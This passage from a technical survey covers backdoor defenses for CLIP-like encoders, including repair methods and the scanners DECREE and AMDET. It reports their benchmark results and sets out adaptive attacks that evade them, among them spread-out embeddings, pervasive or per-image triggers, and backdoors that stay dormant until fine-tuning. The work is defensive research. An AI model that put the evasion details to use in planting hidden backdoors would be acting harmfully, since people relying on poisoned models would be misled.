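CleanCLIP and PAR barely weakened the yellow-patch backdoor, while the two methods that search for adversarial changes did nearly as well as before. This is the clearest evidence that such a search can make up for missing data. But the comparison also changes the amount of training. If each method again made ten passes over the data, 20,000 pairs allowed only 1/25 as many updates as 500,000. Longer training on the small set might have helped CleanCLIP and PAR, though it might also have lowered accuracy.

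GARD also needs a minimum number of images. Against BadVision, the ASR after repair was 15.91% with 10,000 images, 61.10% with 5,000 and 87.59% with 1,000. GARD doesn't need images of the target class. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 target-class images from the set, the repair worked just as well against BadCLIP.

GARD tolerates almost no poison in its clean set. Adding one triggered picture with the target label to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's ASR after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two raised it to 68.68% and five to 83.08%, while accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%. PAR left an ASR of 10.7% with 50 poisoned pairs among 250,000, the same share as four pictures in GARD's set, although that test used a different trigger. A person can check 20,000 pictures far more easily than 250,000 pairs, but the check of GARD's set has to be nearly perfect.

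#### Retrieval and adaptive attacks

ImageNet has no natural captions, so for retrieval Wang and colleagues repaired the encoders again, this time with 20,000 CC3M pairs. GARD left a retrieval ASR between 0.01% and 2.56% for the five attacks in the first table. Clean retrieval fell in some cases, from 81.12% to 73.45% for SIG and from 81.20% to 76.42% for BadVision. InverTune kept it above 80% for both, though half of BadVision's triggered images still retrieved the target. These results show that GARD also works with captions, but not how well an encoder repaired with ImageNet photographs would handle retrieval.

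Two adaptive attacks failed against GARD. In the first, the attacker regularly copies the model during poisoning, applies two GARD updates to the copy and trains the backdoor to survive them. In the second, the attacker trains the encoder in advance to resist GARD's adversarial changes, so that the repair has less to correct. Starting from BadVision, both attacks had an ASR above 99% before the repair and below 1% afterwards. The first attack simulates the repair fairly weakly, because it applies only two updates and the actual repair makes about 3,100. An attacker with more computing power could simulate more of them.

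On one consumer graphics card, the repair took 43 minutes with GARD, 93 with InverTune, 148 with PAR and 215 with CleanCLIP. InverTune spent 74 of its 93 minutes computing the universal perturbation and just over one minute on tuning.

### Using a segmentation model to find the trigger

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* describes a way to find the target label without an adversarial search. It uses a segmentation model, which marks the region of a picture that belongs to a named object. The poisoned CLIP first lists the objects it recognises, and the segmentation model then tries to locate each one. If CLIP ranks "umbrella" first for a picture of a boat and the segmentation model can't find an umbrella, the label is suspect. The method also crops the regions that the segmentation model does find and runs CLIP on each one to see which labels fit parts of the picture.

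The method counts how often each true label occurs with the suspect one and uses these counts to select clean pairs, including more examples of the affected labels. It then fine-tunes the encoder as CleanCLIP does.

With 100,000 pairs, this reduced the BadNet ASR of an encoder trained on CC3M from 99.94% to 9.70%, with an accuracy of 19.42%. Using CleanCLIP with the same number of pairs, Bansal and colleagues reached an ASR of 10.46% and an accuracy of 18.10%. On the poisoned copy of OpenAI's CLIP, 250,000 selected pairs left an ASR of 13.87%, compared with CleanCLIP's 17%. The selection therefore seems to preserve accuracy better but removes little more of the backdoor. For WaNet, the ASR after repair was 12.30%, whereas CleanCLIP left only 0.1% in the original experiments.

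The method also needs pictures that already contain the trigger. In the experiments, the researchers added the trigger to 500 or 1,000 pictures, and the procedure recognised 87% to 90% of them. They did not measure how often it flags clean pictures, though CLIP and the segmentation model could easily disagree about those. A company that suspects its own image collection might have pictures with the trigger to examine, but someone who has only downloaded a checkpoint would not. InverTune and GARD don't need such pictures because they compute the suspicious changes from clean images.

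### RVPT adds learned prompts to the image encoder

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that CLIP is easy to backdoor because it encodes more of an image than a given task needs. To tell dogs from cats, for example, an encoder doesn't have to record the pattern of the sofa or a small sticker on the wall. But CLIP learned from captions that could mention such details, so its embeddings reflect them, and this sensitivity allows a trigger to reshape the embedding.

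The argument explains why a backdoor might be easy to implant, but not the backdoor itself. A clean CLIP encoder also responds to a faint pattern across a picture, yet it doesn't classify the picture as a banana. Poisoned training has to create the link between the pattern and the label. Reducing the encoder's sensitivity to such patterns could still break that link, and RVPT tries to do this without changing any of CLIP's weights.

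RVPT uses visual prompts. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares, represents each square as a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers, where the vectors can influence one another. Visual prompts are extra vectors processed along with these. They don't correspond to any part of the picture, and training sets their values. RVPT inserts prompts at several depths of the network, so they can change how the frozen layers process an image.

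Training adjusts the prompts to reduce two losses. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, falls as the encoder assigns more probability to an image's correct class. The feature-repelling loss pushes the features in the deeper layers away from those the encoder would compute without the prompts. Used alone, the feature-repelling loss would destroy useful information. With cross-entropy added, the encoder keeps the information that distinguishes the classes and loses much of the rest, including its response to the trigger.

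PAR also pushes an encoder away from its poisoned state, but it uses image-caption pairs to restore the match between images and text. RVPT needs far less data, using only a few labelled images per class from the defender's intended task, but those labels are the only guide to what the encoder should keep.

RVPT trains only 0.27% as many parameters as CLIP has, or roughly 400,000 for a model with 150 million parameters, about the size of ViT-B/32. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced ASR on ImageNet from 89.70% to 2.76% against the strongest attacks designed for multimodal models, and that the protection generalises across several datasets.

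That result is for classification. The same mechanism could hurt retrieval, because a caption may depend on details that RVPT trains the encoder to discard. If the task is to recognise dog breeds, nothing in the training helps preserve the information that the dog is next to a red car. An owner who uses one encoder for both classification and search could use the prompts only for classification, but search would then run on the original poisoned encoder.

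### CBPT changes the text for each class

Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), presented in 2025, leaves the image encoder unchanged. If the trigger has moved an image's embedding towards "banana", a defender can correct the zero-shot label by changing the text embedding for "banana".

CBPT first creates images that behave as if they had a trigger. Like InverTune, it computes adversarial perturbations, in this case towards a class it treats as the possible target. A contrastive loss moves the perturbed image's embedding away from that of the original and towards those of selected examples of the suspected class. The resulting perturbation is a dummy trigger, which doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger as long as it moves the embedding in a similar way.

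The second stage tunes the text. An ordinary description such as "a photo of a dog" uses the same words around every class name. Prompt tuning replaces those words with learned vectors, and CBPT learns a separate set for each class. Training adjusts the vectors until images with the dummy trigger receive their correct labels again. Across seven attacks, CBPT averaged 58.86% accuracy and 0.39% ASR.

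Bansal and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on clean images inherits the backdoor of a frozen poisoned encoder. CBPT's tuned class descriptions are much like such a classifier, since each class has one vector that the program compares with the image. CBPT probably succeeds where the linear classifier failed because it uses a dummy trigger to train on images that imitate the attack. Training on clean images did not teach the classifier to separate triggered pictures from bananas.

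The geometry of the embeddings should also allow this separation. In the poisoned encoder that Bansal and colleagues examined, triggered images matched the banana caption but lay far from real photographs of bananas. A new text embedding for "banana" could therefore stay close to the photographs while moving away from the triggered images. This would lower the ASR even if the model still didn't label a triggered image of a dog as "dog".

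CBPT protects a system only when it uses the tuned descriptions. If a user types "a photo of a banana" into a search box, the original text encoder embeds the phrase, and the triggered dog image is still a close match. A class added later has no tuned description until the defender trains one. Systems that use only the image encoder, such as similar-image search or a chat model like LLaVA, get no benefit because CBPT doesn't change the image embeddings.

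## DECREE, which scans an encoder without labels or a classifier

Repair usually reduces accuracy somewhat, even on an encoder that had no backdoor, so it helps to know first whether one is present. DECREE scans an image encoder directly. Feng and colleagues presented it at CVPR 2023 as the first method for detecting backdoors in pre-trained encoders. It needs the encoder's weights and up to a thousand ordinary images, but no labels, captions or guess about the attacker's target. DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder give very different images almost the same embedding. In a clean encoder, a pattern with this effect has to cover much more of the image.

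### Scanning a classifier works only with the right classes

Before building DECREE, Feng and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of training a classifier on the suspect encoder and running an existing scanner on that classifier. Their encoder was trained on CIFAR10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its backdoor made the embeddings of triggered images similar to that of a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on this encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both reconstruct triggers.

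| Classifier | Has the target class | Neural Cleanse (backdoor if above 2) | ABS (backdoor if above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10, animals and vehicles | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners judged the two classifiers that had no class for the digit one to be clean, even though the encoder was the same each time. A defender would therefore need to know which task the attacker was targeting and have data to train a classifier for it. Even then, the scan may fail, as it did in Jia and colleagues' test, and here Neural Cleanse only just crossed its detection threshold.

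For zero-shot classification, a defender could instead scan a fixed list of captions, much as InverTune later did with the ImageNet classes. The scan would only work if the attacker's target were on the list or close to something on it.

### Triggered images crowd together

DECREE does not need to know the backdoor's target because it compares triggered images with each other. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR10 images, with and without the trigger.

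| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Adding the same patch to every image made their embeddings only slightly more alike in the clean encoder, but in the backdoored encoder it gave a thousand pictures of different things almost the same embedding. The attack trained the encoder to place every triggered image near the target, so the triggered images also ended up near one another. A defender can look for this clustering without knowing the target or where in the embedding space the cluster is.

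The 0.99 figure comes from an attack that targets the embedding of one image. Embeddings of triggered images can cluster less tightly when the target is a phrase. In the model that Carlini and Terzis poisoned through captions, pairs of triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78.

### The search for a small shared trigger

Like InverTune, DECREE describes a candidate trigger by a pattern t and a mask m, which gives the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces. The search starts from a random mask and pattern. At each step, DECREE adds the candidate trigger to a batch of N clean images, computes their embeddings and adjusts m and t to make the embeddings more alike. It also shrinks the mask as far as it can while keeping the average similarity above 0.99:

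$$
\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\left(I(\tilde x_p),I(\tilde x_q)\right)>0.99
$$

The tilde marks an image with the candidate trigger added, and the L1 norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The constraint is strict. For embeddings of length one, the average similarity over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean embedding:

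$$
\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\langle I_p,I_q\rangle=\left\lVert\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}I_p\right\rVert^2
$$

The mean of many unit vectors has a length close to 1 only if nearly all of them point in almost the same direction. With an average of 0.99, the embedding of a typical stamped image lies within about six degrees of the shared direction.

Every encoder has at least one solution, because a mask of 1 everywhere replaces each image with the same pattern. What distinguishes a backdoored encoder is how small the mask can become. DECREE measures this with the proportional L1 norm, which is the mask's total divided by the largest total possible. For an image of H × W pixels, this is the average share replaced:

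$$
\mathcal{PL}^1=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}
$$

If the result is below 0.1, DECREE reports a backdoor.

The equation printed in the DECREE paper reverses the mask, so a value of 1 keeps the original pixel, but the accompanying text describes the mask as the share replaced. The equation would not work as printed, because the smallest mask would replace the whole picture, making all images identical and giving every encoder a score of zero. The text's description matches earlier scanners, in which the mask marks the pixels to change, as *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* explains.

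#### A worked example

Suppose the images measure 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, and the search finds one of these two triggers:

- A patch of 5 × 5 pixels that replaces the image completely. The mask is 1 on 25 pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the norm is 25/1,024, or about 0.024. DECREE reports a backdoor.
- A pattern across the whole image that replaces a fifth of every pixel. The mask is 0.2 everywhere, so the norm is 0.2. DECREE passes the encoder.

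The norm combines the trigger's area and strength, and doesn't measure how noticeable the trigger is to a person. A pattern that replaced 5% of each pixel would have a norm of 0.05 and count as a backdoor. DECREE would also flag the second encoder if a smaller change produced the same crowding, because it scores the smallest trigger it finds, not the one the attacker used.

The example counts the mask the same way in the numerator and the denominator. Feng and colleagues divide by 3,072 for images of this size because each pixel has three colour values. The numerator must therefore also count each pixel three times, or even a fully replaced image would score only one third.

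### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The attacker's target was a "priority" road sign, the digit one or a truck, represented by either an image or a set of captions. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 10% of a CIFAR10 picture and 1% of the larger pictures that the ImageNet and CLIP encoders take.

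| Target and training data | Architecture | Clean encoders | False alarms | Backdoored encoders | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 30 | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Image, CIFAR10 | ResNet-34 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Image, CIFAR10 | ResNet-50 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Image, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Image, CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet-50 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
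| Text, CLIP's image-text pairs | ResNet-50 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 33 |

DECREE classified 439 of the 444 encoders correctly (98.9%). Its accuracy by attack type was 99.4% for image targets in encoders trained on images alone, 100% for image targets in CLIP encoders and 93.8% for text targets in CLIP encoders. Three quarters of the encoders were backdoored, so calling every encoder backdoored would have scored 75%. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on that proportion, was 0.998.

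Those results are for strong backdoors. For image targets, Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose trigger worked on at least 99% of images in a downstream classifier. For text targets, they used a measure from Carlini and Terzis to exclude weakly backdoored encoders.

#### How much of this applies to CLIP

Only 96 of the 444 encoders were CLIP encoders, 24 clean and 72 backdoored. All 96 used a ResNet-50, so the test included no SigLIP models and no vision transformers, which many current systems use. CLIP's training data is not public, so Feng and colleagues downloaded a CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images. The clean CLIP encoders therefore appear to be closely related, which makes testing 24 of them weaker evidence than testing 24 independently trained models. Even with independent models, 24 correct results out of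 24 would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 12%.

False alarms matter because most downloaded encoders are probably clean. Across the whole test, DECREE wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean encoders, or 1.8%. If one encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, that rate would produce nearly two false alarms for each real detection. An owner who rejects any flagged download can tolerate this rate, but one who would start an expensive repair may want to run a second test first.

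#### Text targets

DECREE detected all 24 encoders whose target captions were about "priority" or "truck", and 9 of the 12 whose target captions were about "one". Carlini and Terzis had not released their code, so Feng and colleagues reproduced the attack by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on triggered pictures paired with the target captions.

Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the number of captions. The attack used 18 sentence templates, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a blurry photo of the truck", and each gives a slightly different target embedding for the triggered images. This explains why text targets are harder than image targets, but not why "one" was harder than "truck", since both used the same templates. With only 12 encoders for each word, that difference may be due to chance.

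The strict similarity requirement of 0.99 probably makes the problem worse. If triggered images have an average similarity of 0.78, as in Carlini and Terzis's model, even the attacker's trigger doesn't meet it. DECREE has to enlarge the mask until the embeddings are more alike than the backdoor alone makes them, which raises the norm. Feng and colleagues note that a slightly higher detection threshold would have separated all the text-target encoders from the clean ones, but a defender would have to choose it without knowing what kind of target the attacker had used.

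### Images, running time and types of patch

The search doesn't need images from the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR10 encoders with images from STL-10, and the scan still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. The scans of CLIP encoders also had to use outside images. This probably works because the trigger is meant to override whatever an image shows, so almost any varied collection of images can reveal it.

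The number of images hardly mattered either. The average norm for one type of backdoored encoder was 0.037 with 1,000 images and 0.034 with 50. Fifty unlabelled images are far easier to collect than the 100,000 or more clean pairs that CleanCLIP and PAR usually use.

DECREE is fast because it reconstructs one trigger per encoder, while Neural Cleanse reconstructs one for every class. On CIFAR10 encoders, the scan took about 16 seconds for a ResNet-18 and 20 for a ResNet-34. Neural Cleanse took 5 and 10 minutes, and ABS took 3 and 6, but both first needed a classifier that took more than an hour to train. CLIP encoders take longer to scan because their images have 49 times as many pixels.

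Further tests varied the patch, with five encoders for each version. The norm stayed below 0.1 in every case, although some versions came close:

| Patch | Average norm |
|---|---|
| White, 5 × 5 pixels (2.4% of the image) | 0.012 |
| White, 10 × 10 pixels (9.8%) | 0.037 |
| White, 14 × 14 pixels (19.1%) | 0.049 |
| Random texture | 0.016 |
| Purple | 0.081 |
| Green | 0.082 |

The norm for the largest patch is only about a quarter of the patch's actual area. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so a smaller change is enough to activate the backdoor. The reconstructed triggers tended to cluster near the correct corner but did not match the real triggers exactly. The green and purple patches had twice the norm of the white one. Since the figures are averages over five encoders, an individual encoder with a coloured patch could be even closer to the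 threshold.

Feng and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.1 partly by reasoning that an attacker wouldn't use a patch covering more than a fifth of the picture, because people would notice it. That is reasonable for patches, but a pervasive trigger can change every pixel without attracting attention.

DECREE can't search for triggers in text because it adjusts a candidate trigger by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixel colours but not with words. Text encoders therefore need a different search method.

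### From a detected trigger to a repair

A scan that reconstructs a trigger also gives the defender something to use in a repair. Abdelraheem and colleagues combined DECREE with their own method, Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic (TBAR). The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and checks which of the 1,000 ImageNet labels the poisoned model gives them. TBAR then fine-tunes a copy of the model on those images, paired with captions for that label. This strengthens the backdoor in the copy, and the change in the weights shows the direction in which the backdoor lies. The last step moves the original weights the opposite way:

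$$
\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{poisoned}}-\alpha\left(\theta_{\text{copy}}-\theta_{\text{poisoned}}\right)
$$

The number α controls how far the weights move. Abdelraheem and colleagues raised it until the reconstructed trigger stopped working, then usually kept raising it for ten more steps because the real trigger continued to weaken. They stopped earlier if accuracy fell below a set limit.

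They tested this on two CLIP models with vision transformers, which Feng and colleagues had not covered. Each cell gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then attack success rate (ASR), both in percent. CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean image-text pairs.

| Encoder and trigger | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | TBAR with DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 61.69 / 84.48 | 51.41 / 4.11 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 51.02 / 0.05 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
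| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 51.09 / 0.04 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 74.89 / 99.93 | 68.99 / 1.38 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 69.29 / 0.27 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 70.63 / 0.07 | 74.42 / 0.00 |

TBAR preserved more accuracy in every case, and its ASR was below 2% in all but one, BadNet on ViT-L/14. The repair may have ended too soon there, because Abdelraheem and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall only to 98% of its previous level on that model, compared with 90% on ViT-B/32.

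These results show that DECREE can find a usable trigger even when the real one covers the whole image. The triggers it reconstructed from the poisoned models, including those with Blended and WaNet backdoors, were about a tenth the size of the one from a clean model. But when Abdelraheem and colleagues gave TBAR the real triggers for ViT-B/32, accuracy after repair was 60.46% for Blended, four to five points higher than with the reconstructed trigger, and 60.14% for WaNet, three points higher. For the BadNet patch, the reconstructed trigger did no worse than the real one.

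The result also depends on the repair method. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to stop giving the target label to images with the reconstructed trigger, left an ASR of 76.40% for Blended on ViT-B/32 and 99.93% on ViT-L/14. TBAR worked well with the same triggers, so a failed repair doesn't necessarily mean that the scan found the wrong trigger.

### An attack that spreads the triggered images out

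Feng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which trains the encoder with an added penalty for giving triggered images similar embeddings. For each penalty strength, the table shows averages over ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR10.

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy | ASR | Norm | DECREE's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 | Backdoored |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 | Backdoored |
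| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 | Clean |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 | Clean |

The attack escaped detection, but its ASR was 69.9% instead of 99.7%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly have both a high ASR and a high norm, because all triggered images would have to be close to the target yet far from each other.

The table probably overstates how much ASR an attacker must give up to evade detection. The attacker only needs a norm slightly above 0.1, which lies between the second and third rows, and linear interpolation between those rows gives an ASR of about 87%. A backdoor with an ASR of 69.9% is still serious.

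The conflict may be weaker still in zero-shot classification. Suppose the triggered images have an average cosine similarity of c to the target's embedding, T. The mean embedding is at least as long as its component in the direction of T, so the average similarity between triggered images can't be lower than c²:

$$
\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\langle I_p,I_q\rangle\ \ge\ \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\langle I_p,T\rangle\right)^2=c^2
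$$

If the target is an image and c is 0.9, triggered images must have an average similarity to each other of at least 0.81. A caption can be less similar to an image and still determine its label, because it only has to be closer than the other captions. In the invented example at the start, the triggered dog became a "banana" with a similarity of 0.34, so the average between triggered images could be as low as 0.12. Ordinary poisoning makes them far more similar than this, but the geometry doesn't require it. The adaptive test used small encoders trained on images alone, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would lose by spreading out the triggered images in a CLIP model.

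### Pervasive triggers and later attacks

DECREE's threat model assumes that one fixed patch works on every image. Feng and colleagues tried three more attacks from research on image encoders. DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a norm of about 0.08. It missed CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image, and SSLBackdoor, both with norms of about 0.23. Missing CTRL is the more serious failure, because SSLBackdoor had an ASR below 10% and left little for a scanner to find.

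They also tried to plant WaNet and another pervasive trigger in encoders trained on images alone. The ASR was about 10%, chance level for a ten-class test, and they concluded that such triggers rarely work on pre-trained encoders. This doesn't hold for CLIP, where WaNet reached an ASR of 99% in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that an attacker can use CLIP's training captions to tie the trigger to a target.

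Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, explain why slight, pervasive triggers fail in image-only training. This training teaches an encoder to ignore changes such as recolouring, and the triggers resemble those changes. Their attack, INACTIVE, uses changes that people can hardly see but that differ enough from the usual distortions for the encoder to learn. It had an average ASR of 99.09%, and they report that it bypasses DECREE. Their tests covered six training methods, including CLIP.

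They attribute this to DECREE's reliance on visible triggers, but visibility can't be the whole explanation, because a faint fixed pattern over the whole image can have a norm below 0.1, as the worked example shows. INACTIVE's trigger is a learned alteration of each picture, so a single pattern blended into every image may not reproduce it well. If so, DECREE fails here because it assumes that the trigger has a compact, fixed form.

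DSBA goes further by computing a different trigger for each image. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, report norms of 0.15 to 0.36 for encoders trained on CIFAR10, so DECREE would pass them all as clean. The ASR on the corresponding downstream tasks was 93% to 97%. The attack also makes triggered images blend in with clean ones in the embedding space, which undermines DECREE's assumption that triggered images crowd into a separate region. The main experiments used ResNet-18 encoders trained on images alone, so they don't measure how often DECREE would miss a similar attack on CLIP.

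For CLIP itself, DECREE's results depend on the attack. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (2025) tested DECREE on CLIP and on EVA, another image encoder. DECREE detected BadEncoder in both, with norms below 0.1. It missed BadVision, the attack with a faint optimised pattern that also misled InverTune, because the norms were close to those of clean encoders, at 0.220 for CLIP and 0.498 for EVA. Detecting BadEncoder has limited practical value here, because the chat model LLaVA performed very badly with those encoders even on pictures without a trigger, so an owner would probably have rejected them without a scan. DECREE also misses BadCLIP, according to work that Abdelraheem and colleagues cite.

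A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't always defeat DECREE. The search succeeded with the standard Blended and WaNet triggers on CLIP, apparently because a much smaller change had a similar effect, but it failed with BadVision's optimised pattern. A defender could also scan a trusted encoder of the same architecture, such as OpenAI's original checkpoint, and look for a large difference in the norm. This might reveal a backdoored encoder whose norm is slightly above 0.1, but not one whose norm matches that of a clean model.

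A scan before use can also miss a backdoor that is not yet active. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes an encoder whose backdoor becomes active only when a customer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. In a test with ResNet-50 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, the ASR was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. DECREE flagged none of the five encoders before or after fine-tuning, so scanning again once the backdoor is active doesn't solve the problem. The trigger that DECREE reconstructed after fine-tuning did not resemble the real one, and its mask showed no clear location for the backdoor.

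## AMDET and CLIP-Inspector, which scan text encoders and prompt-tuned models

AMDET and CLIP-Inspector look for backdoors that DECREE can't find by searching for an image patch. AMDET scans text encoders for trigger words. It needs no images, only a trusted model from the same family for comparison. CLIP-Inspector scans models that an outside company has adapted through prompt tuning, where a backdoor can sit in a small network added to CLIP and leave both encoders intact. It doesn't assume that the trigger is small, but it needs a list of the classes an attacker might have targeted.

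### Backdoors in the text encoder

The trigger for a text encoder can be a character, a word or a whole sentence. Any text that contains it gets an embedding close to the target's. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) introduced this attack against image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which use a CLIP text encoder to interpret prompts. The generator then draws content or adds an attribute that the attacker chose. Image search that relies on the same encoder is also at risk. According to *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026), poisoning a text encoder also distorts the embeddings of texts without the trigger, especially those close in meaning to the target.

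*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET (Assimilation Matters in Detection) to find such backdoors. DECREE adjusts a trigger in tiny steps, which doesn't work on words. Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either, because CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which makes about 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers alone.

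#### Feature assimilation

A text encoder computes a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the final vectors within a single text are to one another:

$$
\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)
$$

Here N is the number of tokens and x_i is the vector of the i-th token. In backdoored versions of CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP (a CLIP model for longer captions), texts with the trigger typically scored about 0.8, clearly higher than texts without it. Wang and colleagues call this feature assimilation. It resembles the crowding that DECREE looks for, but occurs among the tokens of one text instead of among many images.

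They trace it to attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The result for token i is a weighted average,

$$
o_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\,W e_j
$$

where e_j is the vector of token j, W is a learned matrix and the weights M_ij add up to 1. If nearly all the weight goes to the trigger, every token receives almost the same result and the rest of the text loses its influence. In the backdoored encoders, attention moved to the trigger during poisoned training at almost the same time as the tokens became more alike.

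Attention is strongly concentrated in ordinary texts too, where most of it goes to the opening marker. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the tokens in triggered texts must be more similar to one another. The proof assumes that attention concentrates even more on the trigger than it normally does on the opening marker, so the measurements are better evidence.

#### Searching for a vector instead of a word

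AMDET avoids the problem of discrete words by searching for a vector v that it inserts directly after the opening marker, as if v were the vector of an extra word. Because v can take any value, the search can adjust it gradually. It minimises this sum over a set of ordinary prompts P, where P̂ is the prompt with v inserted:

$$
\sum_{P}\left[-\sum_{i,j}\cos(\hat x_i,\hat x_j)+\lambda\cos\big(T(P),T(\hat P)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(T(\hat P),T^{A}(\hat P)\big)\right]
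$$

The first term rewards similarity between the tokens of the altered prompt. The second rewards a change in the prompt's overall embedding, T. The third compares the suspect encoder with the anchor, a trusted model such as OpenAI's original CLIP, whose embedding is T^A. This term falls as the two models' embeddings of the altered prompt diverge, so it favours behaviour added after the original release.

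The defender needs the weights and about 4,000 prompts, but doesn't need training data, a classifier, or knowledge of the trigger or target. The prompts can come from a public collection or a chatbot. The result is a vector, so AMDET doesn't identify the trigger word. It does give a good indication of the target, because a text-to-image model can turn the altered embedding into a picture. For add-ons to text-to-image models, *TokenScanner* (2026) instead scans the whole vocabulary to find the trigger itself.

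Without the anchor term in its loss, AMDET detected none of the backdoored encoders. This limits AMDET mainly to altered versions of a known model, such as the fine-tuned encoders that people share online. Someone who downloads an entirely new encoder from an unknown publisher has nothing trustworthy to compare it with.

#### Natural backdoors

The same search can succeed on a clean model. Wang and colleagues found a vector for OpenAI's official CLIP that made an image generator produce nearly identical pictures for different prompts. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, like the one InverTune computes for images.

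To separate natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around v. It computes the loss on a grid of nearby vectors and measures the curvature at each point in two directions. Around a planted backdoor the loss usually forms a smooth bowl, so most of the curvatures are positive. Around a natural one it is irregular. AMDET reports a backdoor only if all three conditions hold:

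- The tokens have an average similarity above 0.8 in at least 99% of the test prompts.
- The prompt's new embedding has a negative cosine similarity to the original one in at least 95% of them.
- At least 80% of the measured curvatures are positive.

Wang and colleagues argue that the bowl appears because poisoned training optimised the planted feature, whereas a natural feature emerges only during the scan. This is not fully convincing, because the scan finds v the same way in both cases, by minimising a loss that differs from the attacker's. The filter also misses many natural backdoors, as the false alarms show.

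#### Results on 3,600 text encoders

The test covered 1,800 clean encoders and 1,800 backdoored ones with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. Some attacks tied the trigger to a text embedding and others to an image embedding. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall, assuming each group had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

| Encoder | Detected, text target | Detected, image target | False alarms |
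|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.7% | 90.7% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 98.0% | 94.7% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 79.7% | 78.7% | 0% |

An AMDET scan took an average of 336 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At the error rates measured in the test, if one CLIP text encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, AMDET would raise about fourteen false alarms for each backdoor it found. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate an encoder further, not proof of an attack. For SigLIP, every alarm in the test was correct, but AMDET missed one backdoor in five.

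The 13% false alarm rate is itself uncertain. In a separate set of tests on CLIP with the same thresholds, recall was 97.33% but precision was only 75.65%, which implies that AMDET flagged about 31% of clean encoders. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives the weights λ and γ as 0.1 in one passage and 1 in another. All the clean encoders were fine-tuned on the same collection of captions, so the false alarm rate could differ for encoders adapted in other ways.

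Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker whose training penalized similar tokens. With the strongest penalty, ASR was 97.5% and AMDET still detected 97.14% of the backdoors, almost the same as without the penalty. This is encouraging, but they don't report whether the penalty made the tokens less similar, and they didn't test an attack on the curvature filter.

AMDET also assumes a fixed trigger that overrides any text. A trigger that adds one attribute to a picture, as in *Rickrolling the Artist*, would leave most of the prompt's meaning in place. AMDET requires the embedding to end up with a negative similarity to the original, so it would probably miss such a backdoor, and the tests did not include one.

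### Backdoors in an outsourced prompt

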